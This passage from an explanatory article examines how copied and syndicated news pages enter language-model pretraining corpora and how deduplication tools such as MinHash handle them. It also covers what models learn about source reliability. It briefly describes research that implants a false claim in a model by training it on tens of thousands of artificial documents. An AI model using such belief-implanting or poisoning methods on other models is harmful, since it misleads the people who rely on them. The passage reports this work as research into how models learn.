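# How copied and syndicated web pages distort what language models learn about source reliability

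## How one story reaches many websites and then a training corpus

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. Developers first train it on a *pretraining corpus*, an enormous collection of text, mostly web pages. Some of that text is news, and news publishers have long reprinted one another's stories. The same report can therefore appear in a corpus dozens of times, each at a different web address, from publishers that range from careful to careless.

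The *host* is the website where a copy of a text appears. The *originating source* is the person or organisation that first produced the text. The two are the same for a newspaper's own investigation but differ for much of the news. Corpora usually keep a better record of the host than of the originating source.

### How a story gets republished

A news agency, or wire service, reports stories and supplies them to other publishers. The Associated Press (AP) began in 1846 as a local journalism collective, according to Axios' *AP plans staff cuts, restructuring amid broader business shift* (2026). AP's *Our Purpose* explains that most of its revenue still comes from licensing its journalism to other organisations, although US newspaper groups now account for less than 10% of it. Small newsrooms still receive a lot of AP text. A charitable fund is supplying 200 local and state newsrooms with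 AP election coverage through the end of 2026, according to Editor and Publisher's *AP Fund for Journalism expands election resources to 200 local newsrooms nationwide* (2026).

Syndicates are a separate trade that sells subscribers columns by freelance writers or articles bought from newspapers. *Syndication* in the wide sense means any republication under licence or agreement, so it includes agency copy too. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) report in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* that wire and syndicate material historically made up over half the content of US local newspapers. Their annotators compared front pages from 973 newspapers on four days between 1930 and 1974, and a reproduced article appeared 6.3 times on average. The copies were rarely identical. Agency staff edited a story, a local bureau might edit it again, and the newspaper then cut it to fit the space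 and wrote its own headline.

*Rehosting* is the broadest term and covers any republication on another site, licensed or not. Newspapers with the same owner share articles. *Reading the News* (2026), which describes a corpus from the Swedish group Bonnier News, mentions frequent cross-publishing between the group's titles. Portals such as Yahoo News gather other publishers' articles in one place. Scraper sites copy pages automatically, usually without permission and for advertising income. A company can also write a press release and pay a distribution service to place it on many news sites, where it may look much like a news article.

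Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how common this is in 200,000 English articles from 2017 to 2019. They drew the articles from CC-News, the news archive of the web-crawling project Common Crawl. For 18.9% of them, software found a *near-duplicate* at another outlet, meaning a text that matches except for small edits, cuts or formatting. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many copies had lost their partners. The team then sorted 150 of the detected pairs by the kind of copying:

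| Kind of republication | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Titles of one owner sharing content | 40 |
| Other licensed syndication | 22 |
| Same press release or statement | 8 |
| Another outlet's article on an aggregator | 1 |
| False match (shared login text, templates and the like) | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels and two of the authors checked a subset, so the proportions are rough. The single aggregator pair does not show that scraper sites are rare. CC-News finds its articles through news feeds and sitemaps, as Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026) point out in *Infini-News*, and this favours outlets that maintain them. In RealNews, a different collection of 31 million news articles, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* that content aggregators were especially common among the web addresses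 with the most duplication.

On 6 April 2026 AP reported that it would offer buyouts to some of its own journalists, and copies of the story credit it differently. The copy on the site of PBS, the American public broadcaster, Bauder (2026), *AP says it will offer buyouts*, names both the reporter and the agency. Fortune magazine's copy, Bauder and Lichtenberg (2026), *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists amid wider AI transformation*, has a different headline and adds one of the magazine's own writers to the byline. In Canada, Medicine Hat News' *AP says it will offer buyouts* (2026) carries the line "By Canadian Press", which is a different agency. A forestry news digest lists the story as Bauder (2026), *Associated Press (AP) says it will offer buyouts*, with the right reporter but with a local publication, The Start Beacon, in place of the agency. Jamaica Gleaner's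 *AP will offer buyouts as part of pivot away from newspaper-focused history* (2026) appeared four days later, in British spelling. The wording of the first paragraph also varies between these copies, and it is unclear from them whether AP or its clients made the changes.

### Why ratings belong to whole websites

Most reliability ratings apply to a whole site, and so to every article on it. NewsGuard, for example, employs trained journalists who assess a news site on nine journalistic criteria and give it a green or red label. Rating whole sites is sensible because nobody can check millions of articles one by one, and because editorial habits belong to the publisher. But the label also covers a lot of text that the publisher did not write.

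Unreliable sites sometimes republish reliable text. *An Exploration of Verbatim Content Republishing by News Producers* (2018) followed 92 news sources and found that 67 had copied or supplied at least one article nearly word for word, including some cases of credible content on unreliable sites. A larger study by Horne, Nørregaard and Adali (2019), *Different Spirals of Sameness*, covered 713,000 articles from 194 sources. Several right-wing sites, including the Drudge Report, had repeatedly copied The New York Times, The Atlantic and MSNBC, which copied nothing from them. A site's rating indicates little about the accuracy of such republished text, whether it is a copied news article on a low-rated site or a press release on a site with a green label.

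Copying also gives some evidence about what kind of site is doing it. Horne and colleagues found that most sharing was between similar sites, and *Tell Me Who Your Friends Are* (2021) builds on such patterns. An unknown site that takes its articles from a known conspiracy site, for example, is probably a conspiracy site too. This could help classify the many sites that no one has clearly rated. When Horne and colleagues combined NewsGuard's labels with those of a second rater, Media Bias/Fact Check, 99 of the 159 sources in their table came out as "unknown".

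### From web page to training text

Many corpus builders start from Common Crawl, which has collected web pages since 2007 and publishes them in dated releases, or *crawl snapshots*. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a snapshot of 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, gathered in two weeks. Only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new, so earlier crawls had already visited roughly two thirds of them. The raw files hold each page's full code, including any information about author and date. But pages can be missing altogether if their site issues an *opt-out*, an instruction to crawlers not to collect its pages, usually in a file called robots.txt. If an agency opts out and its clients do not, the snapshot will contain only the clients' copies of its stories.

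Next, a program extracts the text by stripping out menus, advertisements and code and keeping what looks like the article. *PACE* (2026) points out that this step is not neutral, since the extractor determines which information enters the corpus at all. Bylines are at particular risk. The builders of C4, an early and influential web corpus, kept only lines that ended in a terminal punctuation mark (quoted in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, 2026). This rule would delete a separate line reading "By David Bauder, Associated Press", which has no full stop at the end, but would keep an "(AP)" inside the first sentence. This is an inference from the rule, since nobody seems to have counted the credits that C4 lost. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) found that the rule removed around 30% of all tokens, the words and word pieces that models read.

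A document's *provenance metadata* is the stored information about where it came from, such as its address, author, date and origin. The address often survives in a field beside the text, but the rest mostly does not. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares four well-known pipelines (C4, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC) and marks all four as extracting no metadata. Builders could choose to extract it. Lazzaroni and colleagues extracted title, author and date from 1.357 billion CC-News articles and got an author byline for 75.1% of them. A byline can still be wrong, as the forestry digest's was.

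Filtering then removes most of what is left. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how filtering the training data for an open language model reduced 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots to 38.8 billion. The filters removed pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, texts that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or internal repetition, and anything not in English. None of them checks whether a text is accurate or who wrote it. Because they work on each page separately, one copy of a story may pass while another fails, for instance if the host cut it to a few lines.

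*Deduplication* means removing all or most of the repeated documents or passages from a corpus. Software sorts documents into *duplicate clusters*, groups that it classifies as copies of one another, and usually keeps one document from each. In Olmo 3 this reduced 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The addresses of the discarded copies are normally lost, along with the number of copies. The choice of which copy to keep rarely depends on authorship. The Olmo 3 developers kept the most recently crawled one, while Penedo and colleagues picked one at random.

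Much of the repetition in such totals comes from the crawler fetching the same page many times, so they don't measure how many different hosts carried the same text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a corpus of state-media articles drawn from FineWeb, whose makers had deduplicated each snapshot separately. Keeping only the latest version of each address cut the English part of the corpus from 79 million articles to 21 million. The same caution applies to *CuraWeb* (2026), where removing exact copies cut the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion.

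Lee and colleagues give an example of a copied news story from LM1B, a standard collection of 30 million single sentences from news text. One entry opens "MINEOLA, N.Y. - New York officials say", another opens "(AP) - New York officials say", and the two are otherwise identical. An AP story would normally open with both the place and the agency, but each copy kept only one, so a model could learn the report's source only from the second. Since each entry is one sentence long, the full articles may well have carried a credit elsewhere.

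Small differences like these also help copies get past deduplication. RealNews already excluded any article whose first 100 characters matched those of another. Lee and colleagues show two copies of a Reuters story on motorcycles in South-East Asia that both survived. One opens with the story and the other with a photo caption of well over 100 characters. They found that 13.63% of the articles in RealNews still had near-duplicates, compared with 3.04% of the documents in C4. They also warn that a tool that removes repeated passages could delete only the attribution and leave the content, because credits recur across many documents.

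In the last step, training, the model receives the surviving text as a stream of tokens. Unless the developers put a *source label* (a web address or other tag) in front of each document, the address stays in the database. The model can then learn about a source only from the text: a credit inside a sentence, the name of a site in a leftover footer, or other people's remarks about the site.

### One story on 40 pages

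The following example is invented, and later sections return to it. An agency publishes a 400-word story, which ends up on 40 web pages.

| Pages | Host | Text on the page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agency's own site | All 400 words |
| 12 | Local newspapers | All 400 words |
| 12 | Local newspapers | The same first 200 words only |
| 5 | Portals | All 400 words |
| 6 | Scraper sites | All 400 words |
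| 4 | Partisan sites | The story with one 20-word sentence replaced |

The 40 pages hold about 13,600 words, 34 times as many as the agency wrote. This story was copied more widely than most. Of the 12,243 duplicate clusters that Metales and colleagues found, 7,550 spanned just two outlets and 165 spanned more than ten, although a complete archive would have produced larger clusters.

A *source-credibility signal* is anything in the training data from which a model could learn how reliable a source is. These pages provide only a weak signal about each host. The scraper sites carry exactly the same words as the agency, and the partisan pages match the original in 380 words out of 400. If the agency's story is accurate, then nearly all the text on all 40 hosts is accurate, and only a single sentence distinguishes the partisan sites.

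It also matters whether a model treats the 40 pages as 40 independent sources. Metales and colleagues distinguish several questions: whether two texts are similar, whether one derives from the other, whether two reporters gathered their information separately, and whether the claim is true. The 40 pages all come from one source, so they should count once as evidence for what the agency reported. The replaced sentence also creates a *knowledge conflict*, a case in which two documents, or a document and the model's memory, give different answers. If the sentence belongs to the first half of the story, 36 pages carry the agency's version and 4 carry the partisan one; if it belongs to the second half, the count is 24 to 4. A model with a *repetition bias*, a tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often, regardless of who makes it, would favour the agency's version in both cases. That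 is a good result only if the agency is right. If the agency finds an error and corrects its own page, but no other site does, one page has the correct version and as many as 39 still have the error.

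## What copying does to a model's learning about sources

Copying can distort what a language model learns about its sources only if the model learns something about them. Some experiments suggest that ordinary training can make a model absorb statements from one source more readily than from another, even though developers do not usually tell the model which publishers are accurate and predicting the next word does not obviously require it to learn this.

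### How a model can learn which source to trust

The main evidence comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, which first circulated in 2023. They fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available model, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of texts. The version they used had 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The texts covered six simple facts, such as nationality and occupation, about each of 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a meaningless alias, so Cleopatra might appear as "xyz".

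The first stage of fine-tuning mixed definitions, which linked an alias to a real name, with questions and answers about the aliases, for example that xyz was a queen. Each definition contained one of two tags, random six-character strings that each stood for a source. Definitions with the first tag were always right, so if one linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answers about xyz fitted Cleopatra. Definitions with the second tag were always wrong. One might link abc to Socrates while the answers about abc fitted somebody else. The definitions and the questions were separate documents, so the model could learn the difference between the tags only by connecting documents.

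The second stage contained only definitions, with the same two tags but new people and new aliases. Nothing in it showed which definitions were true, and favouring one tag brought no advantage in training. Yet when the researchers later asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. They call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the first stage changed how the model learned in the second without anyone designing it to. The differences were small but consistent across 20 runs, each with fresh tags and aliases. They would be easy to miss, because the model predicted the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, and only its later answers showed that it had made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag.

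The researchers then made the tags less dependable. They let a fraction α of the definitions with the reliable tag be true, and the same fraction of those with the unreliable tag be false. At α = 0.5 the tags carried no information and made no difference to what the model absorbed, but their effect grew as α rose. At α = 0.95 the model absorbed false definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than true definitions with the mostly unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the false ones. If news works the same way, a model would learn less from an accurate agency story on a site with a bad record than from the same story elsewhere.

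The effect first became noticeable in a Pythia model with one billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones. This may be partly because larger models have more general knowledge. A model must have learned that Socrates did not live in Britain, for example, before it can detect that a definition placing him there is wrong. The researchers also found the effect in LLaMA-2-7B and two other model families, and found a weak version in a tiny model they trained from scratch on lists of numbers.

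The second stage also included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, which doesn't fit the others, and it disappeared when they merged the two stages into one. On that test, at least, the model seems to have learned to discount the bad source more than to trust the good one. If so, a website that was new to the model might start with no disadvantage.

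It is also unclear why the effect occurs. Training adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the adjustments for a definition and for its matching questions pointed in more similar directions when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning the definition also changed the model's answers to the questions. The effect weakened as they put more examples in each batch, and practically vanished when one batch held all the data. Pretraining uses large batches, but each is a tiny fraction of the corpus, so it is hard to tell what this implies for real models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), a paper on how models draw conclusions from scattered training documents, offers another interpretation, that the model in effect infers that a source is reliable because this would explain the rest of the data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues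 used only toy data in their experiments, and they list a test on real training data as future work.

### From random tags to real publishers

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment somewhat closer to the news, using invented newspapers. In *Formality is Favored*, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Some biographies opened with "According to" and the name of a newspaper from one of two groups, A and B, which contradicted each other about every person. For some people, the researchers added biographies that named no newspaper, some agreeing with A and others with B. For the rest, the model saw only the two contradictory accounts.

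The researchers tested the model on that second set of people, about whom it had no further evidence. If the added biographies had agreed with A and B equally often, the model favoured each about half the time. If most had agreed with A, the model also favoured A's version for the second set, and a larger majority made this preference stronger. The model had learned which newspapers agreed with most of the other texts. It could not have learned which were right, because all the facts were fictional. On the web, the majority that a source agrees with may consist of copies.

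The position of the source's name mattered. When Li and colleagues moved it to the end of each biography, the model's internal representations no longer separated the two groups. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found little or no effect when the tag came last. A model processes text from left to right, so a name at the end cannot affect how it processes what came before. A model may therefore learn more about the agency from an "(AP)" in the first sentence of a story than from a credit at the foot of the page, though nobody seems to have tested this on real news.

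LLaMA-2-7B also had biases from its original training. When two accounts conflicted, it favoured newspaper style over social-media style in 60.7% of tests, and correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. A scraper site that copies an agency's story also copies its newspaper style and good spelling, and so gains whatever advantage they bring.

There is weaker evidence that the names of real institutions have a similar effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on about 40,000 artificial documents that all supported one false claim, for instance that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then rewrote the documents in several versions, including one that attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, one that attributed them to fictional ones, and one that attributed them to nobody in particular.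 The model's measured belief in the claim was about the same for all three. Replacing technical vocabulary with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but that rewrite changed much more than the apparent authority of the text.

This is a problem for the idea that models learn much from publishers' names, because the cues used here could have appeared in pretraining data. But the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a small effect. Between 2,000 and 10,000 documents were usually enough to implant a claim, so the 40,000 used here may have overwhelmed any difference in trust. The added documents also didn't include a rival account from a less credible source.

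Models have some knowledge of which real publishers are reliable. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) found that three models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it rates as unreliable. The models also tended to classify reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable, so part of this agreement may come from treating right-leaning outlets in general as unreliable. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of outlets correlated at 0.41 with external ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Reliability had little effect on how far the same models changed an answer, and newer and larger models were no better at using it.

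Such ratings do not show how the models learned about the sources. A model can learn that a site has a bad reputation from an encyclopedia article about it or from other people's complaints. It could also learn that the site is unreliable from claims that often conflict with other documents. A scraper site that copies a thousand accurate stories makes its own pages look more accurate, without changing its encyclopedia article.

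### How copying narrows the gap between sites

The size of this second effect follows from simple arithmetic. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, define the accuracy of a web source as the probability that a fact it states is correct. Suppose that a strong site has accuracy *a* and that a weak site's own articles have accuracy *b*. Suppose also that a share *c* of the weak site's pages are copies from the strong site. If the copies are unaltered, are typical of the strong site's output and contain as many facts per page as the other articles, the weak site's observed accuracy is

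(1 − *c*)*b* + *ca*.

The gap between the two sites is then

*a* − [(1 − *c*)*b* + *ca*] = (1 − *c*)(*a* − *b*).

Copying therefore multiplies the original gap by 1 − *c*. For example, a strong site might be right 95% of the time, and a weak site's own articles 60% of the time. If 70% of the weak site's pages are copied from the strong one, the weak site's observed accuracy is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.845, or 84.5%. The gap falls from 35 percentage points to 10.5.

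| Share of the weak site's pages that are copies | Its observed accuracy | Gap to the strong site |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 35.0 points |
| 30% | 70.5% | 24.5 points |
| 50% | 77.5% | 17.5 points |
| 70% | 84.5% | 10.5 points |
| 90% | 91.5% | 3.5 points |

These figures are calculated from invented values, and none was measured on a model. The 70% share is meant to represent a site that mostly republishes other publishers' work. Metales and colleagues found a much lower share of near-duplicates in their news sample, but their figure is an average across all outlets and counts originals as well as copies.

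The 84.5% figure is correct for a page picked at random from the weak site, but wrong for nearly every purpose that depends on who wrote the page. A model that applied it to the whole site would trust the copied stories 10.5 points too little and the site's own articles 24.5 points too much. The second error is probably more harmful, because the site's false claims are in its own articles.

More data can partly make up for a narrower gap. A learner would need about seven times as many checked facts from each site to detect a gap of 10.5 points as reliably as the original gap of 35, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. A host with thousands of pages can supply that many without much difficulty. But a small gap justifies only a small difference in trust, however reliably the learner detects it.

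Copying also makes a trusted site look less reliable when the site carries text from less careful writers. Suppose 30% of the strong site's pages are press releases with an accuracy of 70%. Its observed accuracy falls to 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 87.5%, only 3 points above a weak site at 84.5%. If press releases made up half of its pages, it would score 82.5% and appear less reliable than the weak site, even though its own journalism would be no worse. A press release can also mislead by leaving things out, which an accuracy rate does not measure.

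The test with α gives a rough idea of how a smaller gap might affect a model. In that test, the reliable tag was right in a fraction α of cases and the unreliable one in 1 − α, so the gap between them was 2α − 1. A gap of 35 points corresponds to an α of about 0.68, and a gap of 10.5 points to about 0.55, close to the 0.5 at which the tags made no difference. The comparison is loose, because even weak real sites are mostly right, and the test used random strings and short definitions.

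A model's reliance on a cue may not fall in proportion to the cue's accuracy. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which a score such as "Reward: 5" appeared next to one option. On one set of science questions, a model trained with scores that always marked the right answer chose a wrong answer 94.6% of the time when the score was placed next to it. A model trained with scores that were right half the time did so in 5.3% of cases, even though such scores are still informative when there are several options. Other tests used scores with accuracies between these two levels, and reliance rose steeply near the top of that range. The scores marked answers rather than sources, and the model could see them when it answered. If models respond to source cues in the same way, even moderate copying could remove most of those cues' influence.

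The formula also assumes a learner that can check each fact against the truth. A model can only compare documents with each other, as in the experiment with invented newspapers, and a copy agrees with its original whether or not the original is true. A site full of copies would look well supported even where it repeats the strong site's errors. An outlet that publishes exclusive investigations, which no one else has confirmed, could look less reliable than sites that rely on agency copy.

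Older software for finding facts on the web faced the same problem. Dong and colleagues describe methods that estimate each source's accuracy from the facts it states, then estimate the facts from the accuracy of their sources, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. These methods treat sources as independent, so a copied error can make every site that carries it look more accurate. Methods for detecting copying existed, they noted, but applying them to billions of sources was still an open problem. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) examined 55 websites with stock data and 38 with flight data. The sites shared data with one another, often data of low quality, and a majority of sites supplied the correct value for only about 70% of items. Accounting for copying could improve the results, but wrong information about who copied whom could make them worse.

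A search found no corresponding experiment on language models, in which researchers varied the share of text one source copies from another and then measured how far a model trusts each source. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could start from the two groups of invented newspapers, let group B reprint a growing share of group A's articles under its own name, and test the model on new stories about which the groups disagree. The formula predicts that the preference for A weakens as the share rises, but not how fast.

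### Facts that appear more often are easier to recall

Copying also changes how often each claim appears in a model's training data, regardless of who makes it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, studied OLMo-7B, a model whose training corpus is public. For each of 1,197 facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, they counted the documents in the corpus that mention both the subject and the answer. They then tested each fact, in 12 languages, on versions of the model saved at different points in its training.

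After 400,000 training steps, the probability that the model recalled a fact had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of the fact's frequency, and the correlation was already as strong after 30,000 steps. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from one document to two matters as much as going from 20 to 40. Each further copy of a story should therefore add less than the one before.

For any single fact, frequency is a weaker guide than the 0.93 suggests. In English, the best simple rule predicted that the model would recall facts with at least 108 documents and miss the rest. This rule was right 82% of the time, but the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so predicting that it would recall every fact would have been almost as accurate. The study also observed frequencies without changing them, and common facts differ from rare ones in other ways. For example, many people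 have put common facts in their own words.

Copies of a news story provide much less of that variety. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training* (2026) reports that repeating a text improved performance up to about 20 exposures, after which performance levelled off and then fell sharply. With paraphrases added, models of seven billion parameters or more continued to improve until about 40 exposures, though the advantage shrank with larger training batches. Newspaper versions of an agency story, with new headlines and missing paragraphs, probably fall between repetition and paraphrase. Forty copies are unlikely to teach a model as much as 40 separately written reports.

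Slocum and colleagues found a similar limit on what repetition achieves. With the total number of documents fixed, using more varied documents had little effect on whether the model stated the false claim when asked directly, but a large effect on whether it applied the claim elsewhere, for example when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. For plausible falsehoods, though, repeating a small set of documents many times implanted the claim about as well as using a large set. Most errors in news reports are plausible, such as a wrong date or an inflated number. A model could therefore learn a much-copied error quite easily, even if it did little more than repeat it.

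### Why a repeated error is harder to filter out

If a corpus contains both the right answer and wrong ones, training may favour the right one, but this seems to depend on the kind of errors. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems. Each of the main corpora contained only 5,000 different problems, and each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors were random in one version and consistent in another, where a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem.

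Testing whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than an incorrect one can mislead, as Krestnikov shows. Each problem had 12 possible random errors on average. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong and has not memorised which error went with which problem. It would give the correct solution a probability of 50% and divide the other 50% among the 12 errors, or about 4% each. The correct solution would then win every comparison, even though the model gives correct solutions as a group no more probability than incorrect ones.

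Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the errors that could have occurred and calculates

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error)].

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%, however many errors are possible. A higher score means the model favours correct solutions.

| Model size (parameters) | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, consistent errors |
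|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the model favoured the correct solution over random errors by 9 points, but did not favour it over consistent errors. The smaller models' very low scores do not mean that they gave errors a higher probability because they were wrong, since small models also give some probability to solutions that never occurred in training, which lowers the score. The consistent errors were also slightly shorter than the correct solutions, and shorter texts receive higher probabilities. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the 86-million-parameter model scored 49.3%.

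Krestnikov withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper. Two were that models filter out false rules more strongly when the rules are more complicated, and that the advantage over random errors exists at every model size. Both rested on comparisons with a single error, which at 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 77.6% instead of 59.0%. The third was that models actively prefer consistent errors to correct answers, but this apparent preference reflected the difference in length.

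The basic contrast held in larger models of a different design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. They favoured correct solutions over random errors 54.5% to 56.8% of the time, and over consistent errors 49.3% to 50.7% of the time. In Wikipedia paragraphs where the same false replacement appeared throughout, such as "Japan" for every "France", models again did not favour the true version over the consistently false one, though Krestnikov had only a cruder measure for this. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a calculation. Models favoured the correct answer over it 55.6% of the time, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

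Applying these results to news takes some care. A consistent error in these experiments is one false rule that applies to many problems. The closest equivalent in news is a false narrative that is consistent across many stories, such as a conspiracy theory that several partisan sites share. A copied factual error, by contrast, is a single wrong answer that appears on many pages. Correct mathematical answers also have an advantage that correct news reports mostly lack, because a model can learn to work them out. A model can't use a rule to work out which day a minister resigned, so it has to rely on what the documents report and how many of them report it.

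Krestnikov's other tests suggest how much it could matter whether errors vary or repeat. When each problem appeared with one correct solution and four different random errors, the correct solution received 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from frequency alone. When a single false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, the model favoured the false answer in 90% of comparisons. Forty reporters who each misheard a casualty figure would probably write many different wrong numbers, and the right one might still be the most common in the corpus. But if one agency reporter mishears it and 39 other pages copy the story, all 40 will have the same wrong number.

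## Finding copies that have been cut or edited

To count 40 copies of one wrong number as a single report, a corpus builder must first recognise them as copies. Deduplication tools do this by comparing wording. They differ mainly in how much of the wording has to match, and this determines which clients' versions of a news agency's story they group with the original.

### Identical texts and identical passages

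The simplest method is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and identical texts produce the same code, so software can find them by sorting the codes instead of comparing the texts. But a single extra comma changes the code, so exact hashing misses edited copies. In *From Zero to Hero*, Arakelyan, Avetisyan and colleagues (2026) removed 6.5% of the documents in a corpus of Armenian news with exact hashing, then 16.9% of the remainder with a method that tolerates some differences.

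If the 40 pages in the invented example contained only the story, exact hashing would sort them into three groups: the 24 full copies, the 12 half-length copies and the 4 partisan ones. A different headline or leftover caption on each page would break up all three groups.

A *suffix array* finds passages that recur word for word in documents that otherwise differ. It sorts a text's suffixes, the strings that start at each position and run to the end, in alphabetical order. Lee and colleagues explain it with the word "banana", whose sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Sorting puts strings that begin alike next to each other, so "ana" followed by "anana" shows that "ana" occurs twice. Lee and colleagues joined a whole corpus into one long string, sorted its suffixes, and looked for neighbours whose first 50 tokens matched. Such passages made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4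 and 19.4% of those in RealNews.

This method easily finds the half-length copies, which share 200 words with the agency's story. In the partisan copies, the 380 unchanged words form one passage before the replaced sentence and another after it, and both are usually longer than 50 tokens. If the tool deletes these passages from a partisan page, only the replaced sentence remains, and a length filter may then remove it. If it deletes them from the agency's page instead, the only complete version left could be the partisan one. Lee and colleagues did not test such a case, but it follows from how the method works.

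### How MinHash compares whole documents

Most builders of web corpora use *MinHash*, which tolerates small differences between copies. *FOLD* (2026) describes this kind of approximate matching as the dominant technique for cleaning text corpora, and proposes a faster search for corpora that keep growing.

MinHash first divides each document into *shingles*, overlapping sequences of a fixed number of words. With five-word shingles, "the minister resigned on Friday after talks" yields three: "the minister resigned on Friday", "minister resigned on Friday after" and "resigned on Friday after talks". A text of 400 words has 396 shingles, if none repeats. The *Jaccard similarity* of two documents with shingle sets A and B is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number that occur in either:

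s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

There are too many pairs among billions of documents to calculate this for each one, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function gives each shingle an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each document. Every shingle in A ∪ B is equally likely to have the smallest number. The two documents have the same minimum exactly when that shingle occurs in both, which happens with probability s. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of minimums, called its *signature*.

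To avoid comparing all the signatures, the software divides them into buckets and looks only for documents that agree on a whole bucket. For the FineWeb corpus, Penedo and colleagues used five-word shingles and 112 hash functions, in 14 buckets of 8. Two documents match if all eight values agree in at least one bucket. The probability of this for a given bucket is s^8, so the probability that the bucket fails is 1 − s^8. All 14 fail with probability (1 − s^8)^14, and the chance of a match is

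1 − (1 − s^8)^14.

| Similarity *s* | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.60 | 21% |
| 0.70 | 56% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.80 | 92% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% |

Penedo and colleagues give the last four figures, and the first two follow from the same formula. Finally, the software groups matching pages into clusters of duplicates. If pages A and B both match page C, all three belong to one cluster, even if A and B did not match each other.

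### What MinHash does with the 40 pages

Replacing a 20-word sentence in the middle of the agency's story changes 24 shingles, because some shingles also include words from the neighboring sentences. The partisan version and the original share the other 372 and have 24 each of their own, for a total of 420 distinct shingles. All 196 shingles in the half-length version also occur in the original.

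| Version compared with the agency's story | Shared shingles | Shingles in either text | Similarity | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 396 | 396 | 1 | 100% |
| One 20-word sentence replaced | 372 | 420 | 0.886 | 99.9% |
| First 200 words only | 196 | 396 | 0.495 | 4.9% |

MinHash therefore merges the falsified copy with the original but nearly always misses the honest abridgement, even though the abridgement contains only text the agency wrote. Having 12 short copies doesn't make a match more likely, because identical texts have identical signatures. The likely result is one cluster of 28 full-length pages, including the 4 partisan ones, and another of the 12 short copies. If the builder keeps one random page from each cluster, there is a one-in-seven chance that the full-length page kept will be partisan.

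More hash functions would not help. Lee and colleagues used 9,000, in 450 buckets of 20, which separates similar from dissimilar pairs more sharply but would match the half-length abridgement to the original only about 0.04% of the time. They also checked each match by counting the edits needed to turn one text into the other, and rejected the pair if the count exceeded a fifth of the longer text's length. The partisan copy would pass this check because it differs from the original by only 20 words out of 400, while the abridgement, which differs by 200, would fail.

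*Containment*, the share of the shorter text's shingles that also occur in the longer one, would be a better measure for abridgements. It is 100% for the half-length version. But a builder would also need a different search method, because buckets of this kind retrieve pairs by Jaccard similarity and would miss most abridgements before containment was calculated.

Comparing only the openings of articles also helps, since newspapers often cut from the end. Metales and colleagues used the first 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 English words, and accepted pairs with an estimated similarity of at least 0.6. Their method could not distinguish an 800-word story from a version cut to 400 words, or from one with a false sentence near the end.

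Versions of intermediate length can sometimes connect a short version to the full one. A 300-word version of the agency's story would match the original about 76% of the time and would match the 200-word version about 41% of the time. Such connections seem to be rare in real news. Metales and colleagues found 4,974 clusters with three or more articles, and only 5% of these contained a pair with a similarity below 0.6. In the same clusters, 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one. But their sample was incomplete, so some intermediate versions may have been missing.

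### A test with hand-labelled newspaper articles

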